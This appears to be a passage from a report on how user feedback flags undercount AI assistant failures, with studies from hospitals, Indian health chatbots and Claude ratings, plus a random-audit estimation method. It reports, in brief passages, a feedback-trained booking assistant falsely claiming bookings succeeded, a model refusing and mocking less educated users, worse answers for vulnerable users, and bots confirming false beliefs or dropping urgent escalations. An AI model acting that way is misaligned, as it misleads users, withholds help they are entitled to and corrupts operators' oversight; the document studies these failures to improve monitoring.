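People's own accounts of their checking are more reassuring. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, most of them students, and 67% agreed that they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it. Asked what they always verify, 68% named factual content and 52% named numbers. Even if these answers are honest, checking can miss errors. Many of the programmers checked their code with generic tests that could not have exposed the defect, and some found evidence of the defect but misread it. In the survey, 74% also said they were comfortable telling a chatbot that it was wrong, but they can do this only for errors they notice.

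### When experts notice but don't report

An AI scribe drafts the notes of a medical visit from the conversation. Doctors who use one should be unusually good at noticing errors in the draft, because they were in the room. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed the comments that doctors at the University of California, San Francisco typed into a scribe app from June 2024 to October 2025.

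The 470 physicians used the scribe in 50,123 visits and commented on 467 of them, or 0.93%. Most of the physicians (415) never sent a comment, while one sent 151, about a third of the total. The share of visits flagged for a problem was lower still, because some comments were praise and 15 consisted only of the word "comprehensive".

The researchers set aside 77 comments that were positive, uninformative or unrelated to patient safety. They then used software to group the remaining 390 by topic.

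| What the comments reported | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug names, doses or instructions | 72 | 18.5% |
| Missing details specific to sleep medicine | 67 | 17.2% |
| Poor wording, misspelled names, wrong pronouns | 61 | 15.6% |
| Gaps in the record of discussions, such as the risks of surgery | 59 | 15.1% |
| Statements or medical history credited to the wrong person | 37 | 9.5% |
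| Bad formatting or organisation | 34 | 8.7% |
| Missing or disorganised assessment and treatment plan | 32 | 8.2% |
| Missing or wrong diagnoses and history | 28 | 7.2% |

Some of the reported errors are serious. Doctors reported that the scribe had invented medical conditions and left out how to taper a drug. But the table is a poor guide to which errors are most common. The sleep medicine group seems to come largely from one specialist who commented often, and the group remained even when the researchers limited each physician to ten comments. An operator who used the table to set priorities would still put sleep medicine second.

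Dai and colleagues warn that a lack of feedback does not imply a lack of safety concerns, because physicians may correct an error without reporting it. Physicians have to fix the note for the patient's sake, but reporting the error afterwards is extra work that does nothing more for that patient. In a separate survey, which mostly covered other scribe products, some physicians complained that they had to edit the notes extensively. A census of errors in other products and other consultations found a failure in 31% of notes. UCSF's reporting rate can't be calculated from that figure, but it makes it hard to believe that the 99% of notes without comments were all fine.

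For drafts like these, the user's edits may be a better record of errors than the flags. An operator could compare the scribe's draft with the note the doctor signed. This would capture corrections without any extra work from the doctor, though someone would still have to separate corrections of fact from changes of style.

Users of an AI assistant at a Brussels hospital rated its answers even less often after the pilot ended. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes the assistant, which answers questions about a patient's records and drafts notes. In the one-month pilot, 28 senior physicians could rate 815 of its answers. They rated 47 (5.8%), giving 25 thumbs up and 22 thumbs down. The hospital then opened the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students. Over five months, 1,028 people sent 20,225 messages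 and left 190 ratings, fewer than one for every 100 messages.

Griot and colleagues think the pilot's volunteers were more eager than most users and behaved differently because they knew they were in a study. An operator who uses a pilot to plan reviewers' hours could therefore hire far too many reviewers. Worse, the operator could mistake the fall in flags after launch for an improvement in the assistant.

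The researchers published every rating from the pilot, including two thumbs-up ratings with comments describing errors that a count of thumbs-down alone would have missed. One physician wrote that the assistant had misreported an operation on a patient's eye muscles. Another chose "accurate information" as the reason for the thumbs-up, but then explained that a suggestion about preventing osteoporosis did not fit the patient's drug.

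Sixteen of the 22 thumbs-down ratings included a reason. The reason was omissions in six cases, misunderstanding in three, factual errors in two and hallucination in one. The other four were marked "other", with comments about problems such as an answer in Spanish and a reply that had not arrived after three minutes. Nobody left feedback on note writing, although 73 of the pilot's 482 conversations began with a request to draft a note. The drafts may have been good, or the physicians may have corrected them without reporting the problems, as at UCSF.

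### Failures that surface later or stay hidden

Some failures become visible only when somebody acts on the answer. If a programmer misses the silent defects in the Python tasks, for example, the defects will show up when the code has to handle an unusual case. By then the user may have forgotten which conversation the code came from, and the thumbs-down button is under an answer from weeks ago.

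An operator can recover some of these reports by asking again later. Kim and colleagues obtained detailed accounts from people looking back over a month of ChatGPT use, though they paid for each account. A tax assistant could ask its users in May whether its advice from March had worked out.

When an assistant takes actions as well as answering questions, noticing a failure may not be enough to prevent or reverse it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) distinguishes cases in which the user sees something going wrong but has no real opportunity to stop it from cases in which the user cannot undo it afterwards. Users can still flag these failures to the operator, but a corrected answer no longer repairs them.

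Hidden failures are even harder for users to catch, because the assistant's own account may be the only evidence they have. For instance, a simulated booking assistant that researchers trained on user feedback told users that bookings had gone through when they had not. A user told this would have good reason to give a thumbs-up, and would discover the failure only on arriving at the hotel, if at all.

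Users probably miss more failures when an assistant works alone for a long time, because they see less of the work and rely more on a list of steps or a summary. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people missed errors and felt overwhelmed when they reviewed long records of an agent's actions. Summarising groups of steps shortened the records but could hide errors in how the agent had carried them out. According to the review of earlier research in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a display designed to help people find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy. The same review describes interviews with 17 developers, who oversaw agents mainly through spot checks and rules of thumb.

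Besides false statements, users can miss important choices that an agent makes during a long task without telling them. The agent may fill a gap in the instructions with an assumption, or depart from the instructions. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether monitors can find such choices and point to evidence the user can check. This would let users see and flag some failures that would otherwise stay hidden.

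There is still little direct evidence on what people notice after an agent has worked for hours. The closest figures come from the Python tasks, in which participants left 61% of silent defects unfixed. Those tasks took minutes, and each involved a single function that a participant could read in full. Hours of unattended work would presumably be harder to check, although professional developers can also rely on colleagues and more thorough tests.

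### Failures that users welcome

Some users receive a bad answer and like it. The best evidence on this comes from Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, who studied how people rated conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, with value judgments that aren't really their own, or with actions that go against their values. They divided it into three categories:

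- *Reality distortion potential*: the assistant may give the user a false picture of the world, for example by confirming that relatives and intelligence services are conspiring against them.
- *Value judgment distortion potential*: the user hands moral judgments to the assistant, which may declare a partner "toxic" and say that the user must leave.
- *Action distortion potential*: the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending romantic messages that the assistant scripted word for word.

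The ratings came from a sample of more than 500,000 conversations between late 2024 and late 2025 that users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Claude Opus 4.5 classified the potential in each category as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set that people had also labelled, more than 95% of its labels were within one level of the human label. The researchers then compared the thumbs-up rate for conversations with moderate or severe potential with the rate for all rated conversations.

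The share of thumbs up was above that baseline in all three categories. The pattern held across topics, so it does not arise simply because people rate conversations about relationships more generously than conversations about code.

The higher share of thumbs up suggests that users did not recognise these conversations as bad for them, but it does not prove that they prefer harmful answers. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply, and the researchers treated each rating as a verdict on the whole conversation. A conversation with the potential for harm is also not necessarily a failure. Someone who asks for help with a difficult message and sends it unchanged may have good reason to be happy with the result.

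Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations in which the user's own words suggested that the harm had actually happened. When users had adopted a false belief and acted on it, for instance by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages, the share of thumbs up was still above the baseline. The share was well below the baseline when users had acted on the assistant's moral judgments or sent messages it wrote against their own values.

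Regret probably explains most of the difference. The researchers identified misaligned actions largely from remarks such as "I should have listened to my own intuition", and a person who writes that is unlikely to give a thumbs-up. The low ratings therefore result partly from how the researchers found the cases, which would not include a user who sent a message and regretted it without telling Claude. Someone who now believes in a conspiracy has nothing to regret as long as the belief lasts. So users may flag a failure they first welcomed once it has visibly gone wrong, but a false belief can prevent them from ever recognizing the failure.

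In a separate random sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025, only 0.076% had severe reality distortion potential. But the risk depends heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential in at least one category, compared with less than 1% of those about software. This risk should therefore be a priority for the operator of a companion or coaching app, even if the operator of a programming tool could reasonably address other problems first.

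The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose during the year, and Sharma and colleagues could not establish why. One possible explanation they give is a selection effect, because rated conversations differ from the rest. As models make fewer basic mistakes, users leave fewer ratings about them, so other conversations make up a larger share of the ratings. The mix of failures in a flag queue can change in the same way, even if most of them are no more common than before.

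### What users find that testers miss

Users also know things that a professional reviewer does not. In the Brussels pilot, one physician explained that "the treating ophthalmologist" meant the outside specialist who had referred the patient. Others pointed out that an answer had left out the family doctor, or that a patient had received the cancer drug cisplatin. A reviewer who saw only the question and a fluent answer would have had little reason to object.

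A single comment can also expose a fault that affects many answers. Another physician in the pilot commented that the assistant seemed to have access to imaging reports but not pathology. The hospital's system had failed to index pathology results correctly. A random audit might have found this too, but only if the reviewer knew that the missing results existed.

Research on user-driven auditing, in which ordinary users look for harmful behaviour in a system, supports the same point. *WeAudit* (2025) cites several studies in which users of image generators discovered harmful biases that expert auditors had missed. Companies have tried to use this ability. In 2021, for example, Twitter held a public "algorithmic bias bounty" contest to find harmful biases in its image-cropping software.

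Users can catch failures in cases that testers didn't think to try, because they bring their own faces, jobs and problems. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* gives the example of an Asian student who asked the image tool Playground AI to make her headshot more professional. The tool lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. She could see what was wrong without any training in auditing because she knew what she looked like.

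Biases are harder to see when they appear only as a pattern across many outputs. If an image generator draws a man when someone asks for a doctor, that user has no particular reason to complain, even if nearly all the doctors it draws are men.

The people in the auditing studies were also looking for problems, so the studies show what motivated users can do. An operator can expect less from people who are trying to finish a task and happen to see a button. Asking a group of users to spend an afternoon looking for faults may produce reports that the operator would never get through the button.

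Personalised assistants give operators a further reason to listen to users. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that auditors, who often simulate a conversation and examine the outputs, can miss harms that arise from how a particular person uses a personalised tool. Nobody else has that person's history with the assistant, so the user may be the only one who can report the harm. However, the Claude ratings suggest that some of these users will give a thumbs-up instead of reporting it.

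## Designing the flag for users with little schooling or little experience of AI

Most participants in studies so far were programmers, doctors, students or regular chatbot users. Many assistants also serve *low-literacy users*, a term that covers people with little schooling, weak reading or little experience of digital tools. These difficulties don't always occur together, and each calls for a different design. Someone who reads poorly may manage well with speech, while a fluent reader who is new to chatbots may not know that users can object to an answer.

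### A health chatbot in rural Rajasthan

India has nearly a million Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), community health workers who visit households to advise on matters such as pregnancy and vaccination. They start with three to four weeks of training. They take their questions to their supervisors, auxiliary nurse-midwives with 18 months of training. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) describes a 107-day trial in which 20 ASHAs in Rajasthan used a WhatsApp chatbot. The chatbot answered in Hindi, in text or speech, from government handbooks and guidelines.

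Of the 18 ASHAs interviewed, three had less than a tenth-grade education, nine had finished twelfth grade and six had degrees. They had used smartphones for almost six years on average. So most were limited mainly by their medical training and experience with digital tools, although some found it hard to read or type Hindi.

Of the 1,761 messages the ASHAs sent, 1,040 were taps on follow-up questions the bot had suggested, 470 were voice messages, and only 251 were typed. The bot sent a poll asking "Is this answer helpful?" with about a fifth of its answers, and 95.7% of the replies were "Yes".

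When the bot found no answer in its documents, it said "I don't know" and forwarded the question to several nurse-midwives. It passed on an answer only when at least three of them agreed. Of the 264 questions it forwarded, only 19 reached a consensus answer, which took 59 hours on average. By then the ASHAs had usually found an answer elsewhere.

The 15 nurse-midwives ignored most of the requests. The bot asked them 6,915 times whether they would take a question, and they said yes 1,491 times. Most saw no incentive to answer, and some found the questions too basic. Others worried that colleagues would learn what they didn't know, so they ignored difficult questions rather than admit they couldn't answer them.

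The model triggered the escalations in this trial, so the trial offers only indirect evidence about user flags and no reporting rate for them. It does show how easily escalation can fail at the review stage. If reviewers ignore most requests, a better flag button only makes the queue longer, and a user who waits two and a half days for a reply has little reason to flag again.

### Trust, fear and misheard speech

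Some of the bot's answers were probably wrong, despite the 95.7% figure. In a pilot, field workers from Khushi Baby, which ran the trial with the researchers, asked the bot 374 questions. Of the 299 answers other than "I don't know", they judged nine inaccurate and 17 incomplete. During the trial the bot answered about 1,350 clinical questions, so at the pilot's rate roughly 40 answers would have been inaccurate. The true number could be lower, because the team corrected faults after the pilot, or higher, because one of the two doctors who graded the bot's answers scored their accuracy at 85%.

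Trainers had warned the ASHAs that the bot could be wrong and asked them to report inaccuracies. But when the researchers interviewed them after two months, only one of the 18 recalled answers that conflicted with what she thought. She gave two examples, and the bot was right both times. It had recommended taking iron tablets in the morning on an empty stomach, while she believed in taking them at night after food. She asked her nurse-midwife, who wrongly agreed with her. The bot had also listed helping victims of violence among an ASHA's duties. She thought her job was limited to health, and she let the matter drop.

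If she had flagged these two answers, both flags would have been mistaken, and a reviewer who knew no more than her nurse-midwife would have upheld the first one.

The bot's official connections gave the others a reason not to look for mistakes. Its welcome messages named the state's health ministry as a partner, and one ASHA explained that "whatever the government says is correct". Many first tested the bot on questions they could already answer, and checked less as it kept getting these right. Its "I don't know" replies increased their trust further by suggesting that it would admit when it had no answer. In the flag formula, all this lowers *n*, the chance that a user notices a failure.

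Fear affected what the ASHAs would put in writing. Many found the bot a relief because supervisors had scolded them for not knowing basic things. One asked it what to do after she mixed up two babies' vaccines. But Khushi Baby had monitored the ASHAs' use of other apps, and a few suspected the organization was reading these questions too. One typed a question about menstruation and then deleted it because she thought the man who had introduced the bot was writing the replies. Another did not dare ask about domestic violence in case the question leaked and harmed the woman's family.

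A flag would worry these users even more, because it is a request for a person to read the conversation. Some ASHAs also thought the trial was evaluating them and asked as many questions as they could. People who believe this may well answer "Yes" to a poll about helpfulness just to be safe. Ramjee and colleagues acknowledge that a wish to please the researchers may have affected their results.

Transcribing voice messages also introduced errors. The system transcribed a question about a newborn's slow breathing as one about a "slow mother-in-law", because the Hindi words sound alike, though the bot inferred what the ASHA meant. It transcribed the tuberculosis vaccine BCG as "BCC", and a nurse-midwife ignored the question because she had never heard of a vaccine by that name. Voice messages made up 27% of what the ASHAs sent but 38% of the questions that the bot forwarded.

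When the bot could not answer a voice message, it showed the ASHA its transcript so that she could rephrase. Some ASHAs then realised how often it misheard them, and a few stopped asking critical questions by voice. But the bot showed the transcript only with "I don't know" replies. If it misheard a question and confidently answered the wrong one, the ASHA had to work that out from the answer.

Two of the ASHAs' habits would also reduce the number of flags. One ASHA asked the bot how to protect newborns from a heatwave and played the answer aloud to 16 or 17 colleagues. The log records a single answer, which only the person holding the phone could have flagged. Many ASHAs also deleted their chats regularly because their phones were short of storage. Deleting a chat removes any flag button attached to its answers, so a user who later discovers a mistake can no longer flag it there.

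### When users reject good advice

Schooling can also affect which answers people object to. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) showed 100 adults on a campus in Bangalore pairs of conversations between a patient and a chatbot. The complaints were a cold, viral diarrhoea in a small child, and a tension headache. Both chatbots asked similar questions and reached the same correct diagnosis, but one recommended treatment based on clinical guidelines, such as rest and fluids for the cold, with paracetamol if the fever rose. The other followed common local practice and prescribed antibiotics for the cold, an antidiarrhoeal drug for the child and an injection for the headache.

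Participants said which bot's advice they would accept for each illness, and the researchers counted a bot as preferred if a participant chose it at least twice. Overall, 54% preferred the bot that overprescribed, which is not significantly more than half. But 64% of those with a university degree preferred the guideline bot, compared with 28% of those whose schooling had ended by twelfth grade.

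The reasons they gave had little to do with medicine. Many expected a consultation to end with a prescription and didn't count advice to rest as treatment. One participant said that the guideline bot "seems like a scam". Only two of the 100 mentioned that antibiotics don't work against viruses.

These participants chose between transcripts and had no flag button, but their choices suggest that a thumbs-down would mislead the operator in two ways. Users who expect a prescription would flag correct advice to rest, which raises *g*, the chance of a flag on a good answer. They would also welcome the unnecessary antibiotics, and so would not flag them. An operator who changed the bot to reduce flags on correct advice would make it worse, particularly for people with less schooling.

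Participants accepted the good advice much more readily when it came with a short explanation. The researchers tested this with another 100 people by adding a note to the guideline bot's advice, for example that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and not the common cold, and 85% preferred that bot. The gap between education groups narrowed in absolute terms only because almost everyone shifted toward the guideline bot, and a significant difference remained.

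Operators can easily have their assistants give reasons for their advice, which should reduce false flags. But an explanation may also make a wrong answer more convincing. The overprescribing bot never gave a reason for its advice, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a good reason from the effect of any reason. One participant liked the explanation because it showed that the bot was "educated".

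### Who checks a chatbot's answers

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) directly observed whether people check a chatbot's suggestions. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice factual questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's suggestion, and half of the suggestions were wrong. Participants could search the web freely, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

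Eighty-two people opened ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 never opened one. The researchers detected no difference in how often people checked the chatbot's right and wrong answers. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult an outside source, although the researchers measured trust only after the task, when the wrong answers might already have lowered it.

People who knew more AI terms did not check significantly more often, but they were more likely to choose the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. So teaching new users about AI may help them judge conflicting information, but may not lead them to look for it more often.

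Half the participants saw a cheerful version of the chatbot with emojis, and they agreed with its wrong answers more often than the others did. Designers may be tempted to give a bot for nervous beginners this kind of personality. ASHABot's display name, for instance, meant "a female friend of ASHAs". A friendly tone may encourage people to ask questions, but it could also make them slower to reject a bad answer.

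Two-thirds of the participants had degrees, and the analysis left education out, so these results concern trust in AI and experience with it, not schooling. But they suggest that operators cannot count on wrong answers to make users suspicious. A person who never checks other sources can flag an answer only if it seems wrong or something goes wrong afterwards.

### More failures and fewer flags for the same people

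Some models have also given worse answers to users who said they had little education. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small model Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions. They put a short biography of the supposed user before each question, and varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin. One set of questions tested common misconceptions, and the other tested school science.

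On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users than when given no biography. They were also less accurate for non-native speakers of English, and accuracy dropped most for users who were both. Results on the science questions were more mixed, and GPT-4's small decline for less educated users was not statistically significant.

Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer about 11% of the questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. In some refusals it told the user that the topic was outside their life experience, although it answered the same question correctly for others. The researchers read its refusals to less educated users and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of them.

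Most of the biographies were invented, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on stereotypes that may exaggerate the effect. Few people introduce themselves to an assistant this way, though an assistant with a memory feature may store similar facts. The models date from 2024, so the results don't show how large the gap is in current assistants. The test is easy to repeat, and anyone who serves such users should run it on their own system.

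A user's writing can have a similar effect even when the user gives no biography. *Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that models' answers tend to mirror the organisation and vocabulary of the prompt, but not its grammar and spelling, so people who write less fluently get text that is less well organised. Someone who uses an assistant to make up for weak writing may therefore get weaker writing from it, and is less able to notice.

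If the users who get the most failures also report the smallest share of them, they can end up sending the fewest flags. In an invented example, two groups each receive 10,000 answers. Among users with more schooling, 4% of answers are failures and users flag 5% of those, which gives 400 failures and 20 flags. Among users with less schooling, 8% are failures and users flag 1% of those, which gives 800 failures and eight flags. An operator who looks only at the flags will conclude that the assistant serves the second group better, even though it fails that group twice as often.

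The lower reporting rate in this example is a plausible guess. ASHABot's users trusted it highly and reported almost no problems, but the trial had no comparison group with more schooling. The operator needs data from outside the flag channel to find out how many reports are missing from each group.

### Users who play down their symptoms

A patient who is frightened, unable to pay for care or unable to lose a day's wages may have a strong reason to want the less cautious answer. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested how three WhatsApp health chatbots in India, South Africa and Kenya respond to such people. A language model played the users, and local staff compared its behaviour with real conversations.

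In one test, a woman 32 weeks pregnant reported that her baby was moving less, and the Kenyan bot correctly told her to seek urgent care. She replied that she had felt a couple of small movements and that babies sleep a lot. The bot then said this could be normal and dropped the escalation. In another test, the bot agreed that bleeding at 18 weeks was usually not a problem if it was light and had stopped quickly. The researchers saw the same pattern in bots built on ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma, a medical model.

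At first the Kenyan bot maintained its escalation in only two of nine scenarios where the user played down symptoms. After several rounds of changes, it did so in all nine. The comparison is rough because, in the early rounds, a fault let details from one test conversation carry over into the next. Another language model judged the conversations, and the first two researchers work for the company behind the framework. Even so, the transcripts show that a bot can identify an emergency and then let the patient talk it out of its advice.

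Mittal and colleagues argue that user feedback is unlikely to reveal these failures, because the person who wanted reassurance has just received it. If the pregnant woman flagged anything, it would probably be the first answer, which was correct. For symptoms like hers, an operator should not let a user's objection cancel an escalation. The bot can help with the obstacle behind the objection, for instance by suggesting that a neighbour go with her, but only a clinician should close the case.

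The software around the model can also misclassify polite replies. In one test, the Kenyan bot raised a concern about high blood pressure after a birth, and the system treated the user's polite reply as the end of the conversation and closed it. The developers changed the rule so that a session cannot end while a serious concern is open. Counting "thanks" as evidence that an answer was good risks the same mistake.

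An automatic trigger can protect users who would never flag, but it can miss cases too. *MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a maternal-health chatbot for Indian users, many of whom have little health knowledge. The chatbot screens messages for danger signs before the model answers, then checks the answer. On 450 test questions in English, Hindi and Assamese, it escalated 97% of the cases that needed emergency care and 80% of those that needed care the same day. It missed no immediate emergencies in English, one in Hindi and three in Assamese. These numbers are too small to rank the languages, but they are a good reason to test the trigger in every language users write in.

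### What makes feedback richer

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, asked why people tell assistants so little about what went wrong. They interviewed 11 experienced users and five people with little experience of complex tasks, including teachers, retired people and domestic workers. The inexperienced users tended to give up when an answer was poor. Some had not known they could give feedback, and others said ChatGPT had never asked for any.

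The experienced users knew they could object but often found it too much work. The assistant lost track of the task, so they had to explain everything again. They also had to spend time checking whether it had followed a correction. They struggled to put problems into words and found it easier to type "try again" than to describe what to change.

The researchers then built a chat interface that lowered some of these barriers. Users could highlight a passage and comment on it, or open a separate panel where the assistant asked short questions to help them work out what they wanted. They could also compare two versions of an answer, undo a step, or ask the assistant to explain how it had used their feedback. Twenty people each wrote one text with this interface and another with ChatGPT.

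With the new interface, 58% of corrective messages referred to the user's goal, up from 32%, and 91% specified what to change, up from 66%. Messages were more than twice as long. Clarity did not improve significantly, and nine of the 20 participants still felt the burden of giving the right feedback was on them. Participants rated the finished texts about the same as those they had written with ChatGPT.

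All 20 participants spoke fluent English, and their median education was a bachelor's degree. Extra panels and comments could easily be a further obstacle for someone who reads slowly. The feedback also went to the model, not to a human reviewer. Two of the ideas should still transfer to a simple flag. Users could point at the part that is wrong, and the assistant could ask a short question so that they don't have to compose a complaint.

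### Choosing a design

Several features of these systems could make it easier for low-literacy users to flag a failure. None of these studies compared flag designs among such users, so the choices below are proposals that haven't been tested with them, even where a deployment already used something similar. A fair test would count the real failures users report as well as the total number of flags, because a more prominent button could attract only more false flags.

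**One-tap flags.** The ASHAs sent 59% of their messages by tapping and 14% by typing, so a button under each answer would suit how they already used the bot. But they were tapping to learn more, and criticising a source that carries the government's name may feel very different. A reviewer also can't tell from a tap alone what the problem is, so the bot could follow it with a few spoken and written options, such as "I think this is wrong", "I don't understand" and "This is not what I asked". The last would help reviewers separate misheard questions from bad answers.

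Users who find typing hard could record a spoken flag. The reviewer should get the recording as well as the transcript. In the ASHABot trial, the system transcribed "weight" as "devotional song" in one question, and nurse-midwives answered it correctly after listening to the original. The recording control also needs careful design, because ASHAs and nurse-midwives preferred the dictation button on their phone's keyboard to WhatsApp's voice message, which requires the user to press and hold. The main risk is that other people may overhear. In interviews the women lowered their voices for sensitive subjects, and not every user can complain aloud at home about advice on contraception.

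To check that users have understood its answer, the bot could ask what they are going to do, for example "How many tablets will you give, and when?" A poll about helpfulness mostly measures whether people are content, and the Bangalore participants show that people can be content with bad advice. If the user's reply doesn't match the bot's answer, the system can send both to a reviewer. This would catch misunderstandings and some misheard questions even when the user is satisfied, but not a wrong dose that the user has understood correctly. The question could also feel like an exam to people whose supervisors have scolded them for not knowing things, so the bot should say that it is checking its own explanation.

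The flag could show the name of the person who will read it and when they will reply. In *Lessons from deploying HealthBots with experts-in-the-loop*, Ho and Jain report that patients trust an answer much more when the bot names the doctor who verified it. This is the developers' own observation about verified answers, not a measurement of flags. A name would also have corrected the ASHA who thought a male field worker was writing the replies. But the wrong name would discourage people from using the flag. Many ASHAs liked the bot because they could avoid asking their supervisor, so an operator should choose a reviewer who has no say over the user's job. The operator also needs enough reviewers to reply when promised, or the promise will do more harm than good.

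The operator can hide the user's identity from the reviewer and still deliver the reply, as the Michigan course tool did. Users have to know this and believe it. The ASHABot team did not share conversations with supervisors, yet some ASHAs still expected the bot to reveal who had asked. Anonymity can also make a flag harder to resolve. Nurse-midwives could not answer some questions about doses because they didn't know whether the patient was the mother or the newborn, and the system gave them no way to ask. An anonymous channel therefore needs to let the reviewer ask questions and the user answer them. In an emergency the reviewer may need to know who and where the patient is, so the bot should explain that exception before the user sends anything.

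**Prompts at chosen moments.** Some inexperienced users said that nobody had asked for their feedback, which is easy to change. ASHABot sent its poll with a fifth of its answers, but a prompt may be more useful after the user has learned something. A bot that advised on a baby's fever could ask the next day how the baby is. It could also ask after a voice message whether it understood the question. If the prompts come too often, people will press "Yes" to make them go away. People in pain or in a hurry are also unlikely to examine an answer, as one Bangalore participant said to explain why the extra information did not help.

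**Help from an intermediary.** A relative, colleague or community worker can read an answer aloud, explain it and press the flag. ASHAs already ask the bot questions for their colleagues, though the trial did not examine whether this helped anyone to spot mistakes. A helper can see problems that the user cannot, but may also have mistaken beliefs. The nurse-midwife who was wrong about iron tablets, for example, would have encouraged a false flag. A helper may also keep quiet about a failure that reflects badly on their own work, and the user has to reveal a private question to get help. The system should record whether the user or the helper raised the flag, so that the reviewer knows whose judgment it represents.

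Staff can phone users without waiting for a flag and ask what the assistant told them, what they did and how it turned out. Calls require no reading and can reach people who have deleted the chat or never knew about the button. In the ASHABot trial, a field worker kept in regular phone contact with every participant to solve problems and encourage use, but the researchers did not measure whether the calls uncovered wrong answers. Calls take a lot of staff time, more than 33 hours for 200 calls if each lasts ten minutes. People may also be more polite to a caller than in a poll, especially if the caller works for the organisation that provides the assistant, so it would help to ask what happened before asking what they think of the assistant.

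## Estimating the failures that nobody reported

An operator cannot phone every user, but a few hundred reviews are often enough to estimate how many failures went unreported.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant serves two groups of users in a month, and that users flag only real failures.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Failure rate | 4% | 10% |
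| Failures | 3,200 | 2,000 |
| Reporting rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Flags | 160 | 10 |
| Flags per 10,000 answers | 20 | 5 |

The operator knows only the numbers of answers and flags. Ranking the groups by flags puts them in the wrong order, as in the earlier comparison of users with more and less schooling. The assistant seems to serve group A four times worse than group B, but it actually fails group B 2.5 times as often as group A. Collecting flags for a year would give the same ranking.

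### Adding a random audit

The remedy is to review some of the answers that nobody flagged:

1. Wait until users have had time to flag, then list the flagged and unflagged answers in each group.
2. Review every flagged answer and count the failures.
3. Draw 1% of the unflagged answers at random and review those too.
4. Count each failure in the random sample as 100 failures, and add the flagged ones.

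In group B, a 1% sample of the unflagged answers contains 200 answers, and about 20 of them will be failures. Each sampled failure represents 100 answers, so the 20 represent about 2,000 failures, and adding the ten flagged failures gives an estimate of 2,010. The 95% range is roughly 1,200 to 2,800. If the operator repeated the audit many times and calculated a range each time, about 19 in 20 of those ranges would contain the true number. In group A, the operator will find about 30 failures in about 800 reviews, which gives an estimate of 3,160 and a range of roughly 2,100 to 4,200.

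That is a failure rate of about 10% for group B (between 6% and 14%) and 4% for group A (between 2.6% and 5.3%). So with a typical sample, the operator learns that the ranking by flags was wrong. The whole exercise takes fewer than 1,200 reviews, or about 39 hours at two minutes each.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the samples that could have been drawn equals the true number. Each unflagged failure has a 1 in 100 chance of entering the sample. If it does, it adds 100 to the estimate, and otherwise it adds nothing, so on average it adds one. The average total is therefore the number of unflagged failures. This is true whatever reasons users had for staying silent, such as missing the failure, fearing the reviewer or liking the answer.

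The argument also works when answers have different chances of selection, as long as the operator knows each chance and counts each failure as one divided by that answer's chance. Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It fails if some answers have no chance of selection, for example because users deleted the conversation before the draw, or if a reviewer swaps a tedious answer for a more interesting one.

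Lyles, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics*, proposed the same design for disease testing. In their example, residents of a retirement community can volunteer for a test on Monday mornings. Those who volunteer are more likely to have symptoms, so their results say little about the whole community. Staff therefore test a random sample as well, and estimate

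total cases = cases among volunteers + (cases found only by the sample ÷ sampling probability)

Lyles and colleagues want staff to draw the sample after voluntary testing closes, so that being selected cannot affect who volunteers. For an assistant, the more likely problem is that a user flags a failure after it has been sampled. If that failure counts as 100 in the sample and again as a flag, the total is too high. The operator should set a closing date for flags and leave later ones for the next month.

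In their simulations, the random sample combined with voluntary tests gave far more precise estimates than the random sample alone, but about 55% of the simulated cases volunteered for a test. Flags cover only 0.5% of the failures in group B, so they do almost nothing to narrow the range of the estimate for that group. The width of the range depends mainly on how many failures the random sample contains. With 20 failures, the range extends about 40% either side of the estimate, and with 100 failures, about 20%.

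Reporting systems can miss many failures even when their users are professionals, as in hospitals. HHS OIG's *Hospitals did not capture half of patient harm events*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department, checked whether hospitals had recorded harm that investigators had already identified. Daily Briefing's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports that the investigators found 299 harm events among 770 Medicare patients and that hospitals answered questions about 266 of them. Of those 266, 49% were missing from the hospitals' reporting and surveillance systems, a percentage the hospitals could not have calculated from their own reports.

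### Giving some answers a higher chance of review

In a uniform 1% sample, 800 of the 1,000 reviews go to group A because A is larger. The operator could instead review 500 unflagged answers from each group. Each failure found in B's sample would then represent about 40 failures in that group, and each one found in A's sample about 160. B's range would narrow to roughly 1,500 to 2,500, while A's would widen to between 1,900 and 4,500, so the difference between the two failure rates would be clearer.

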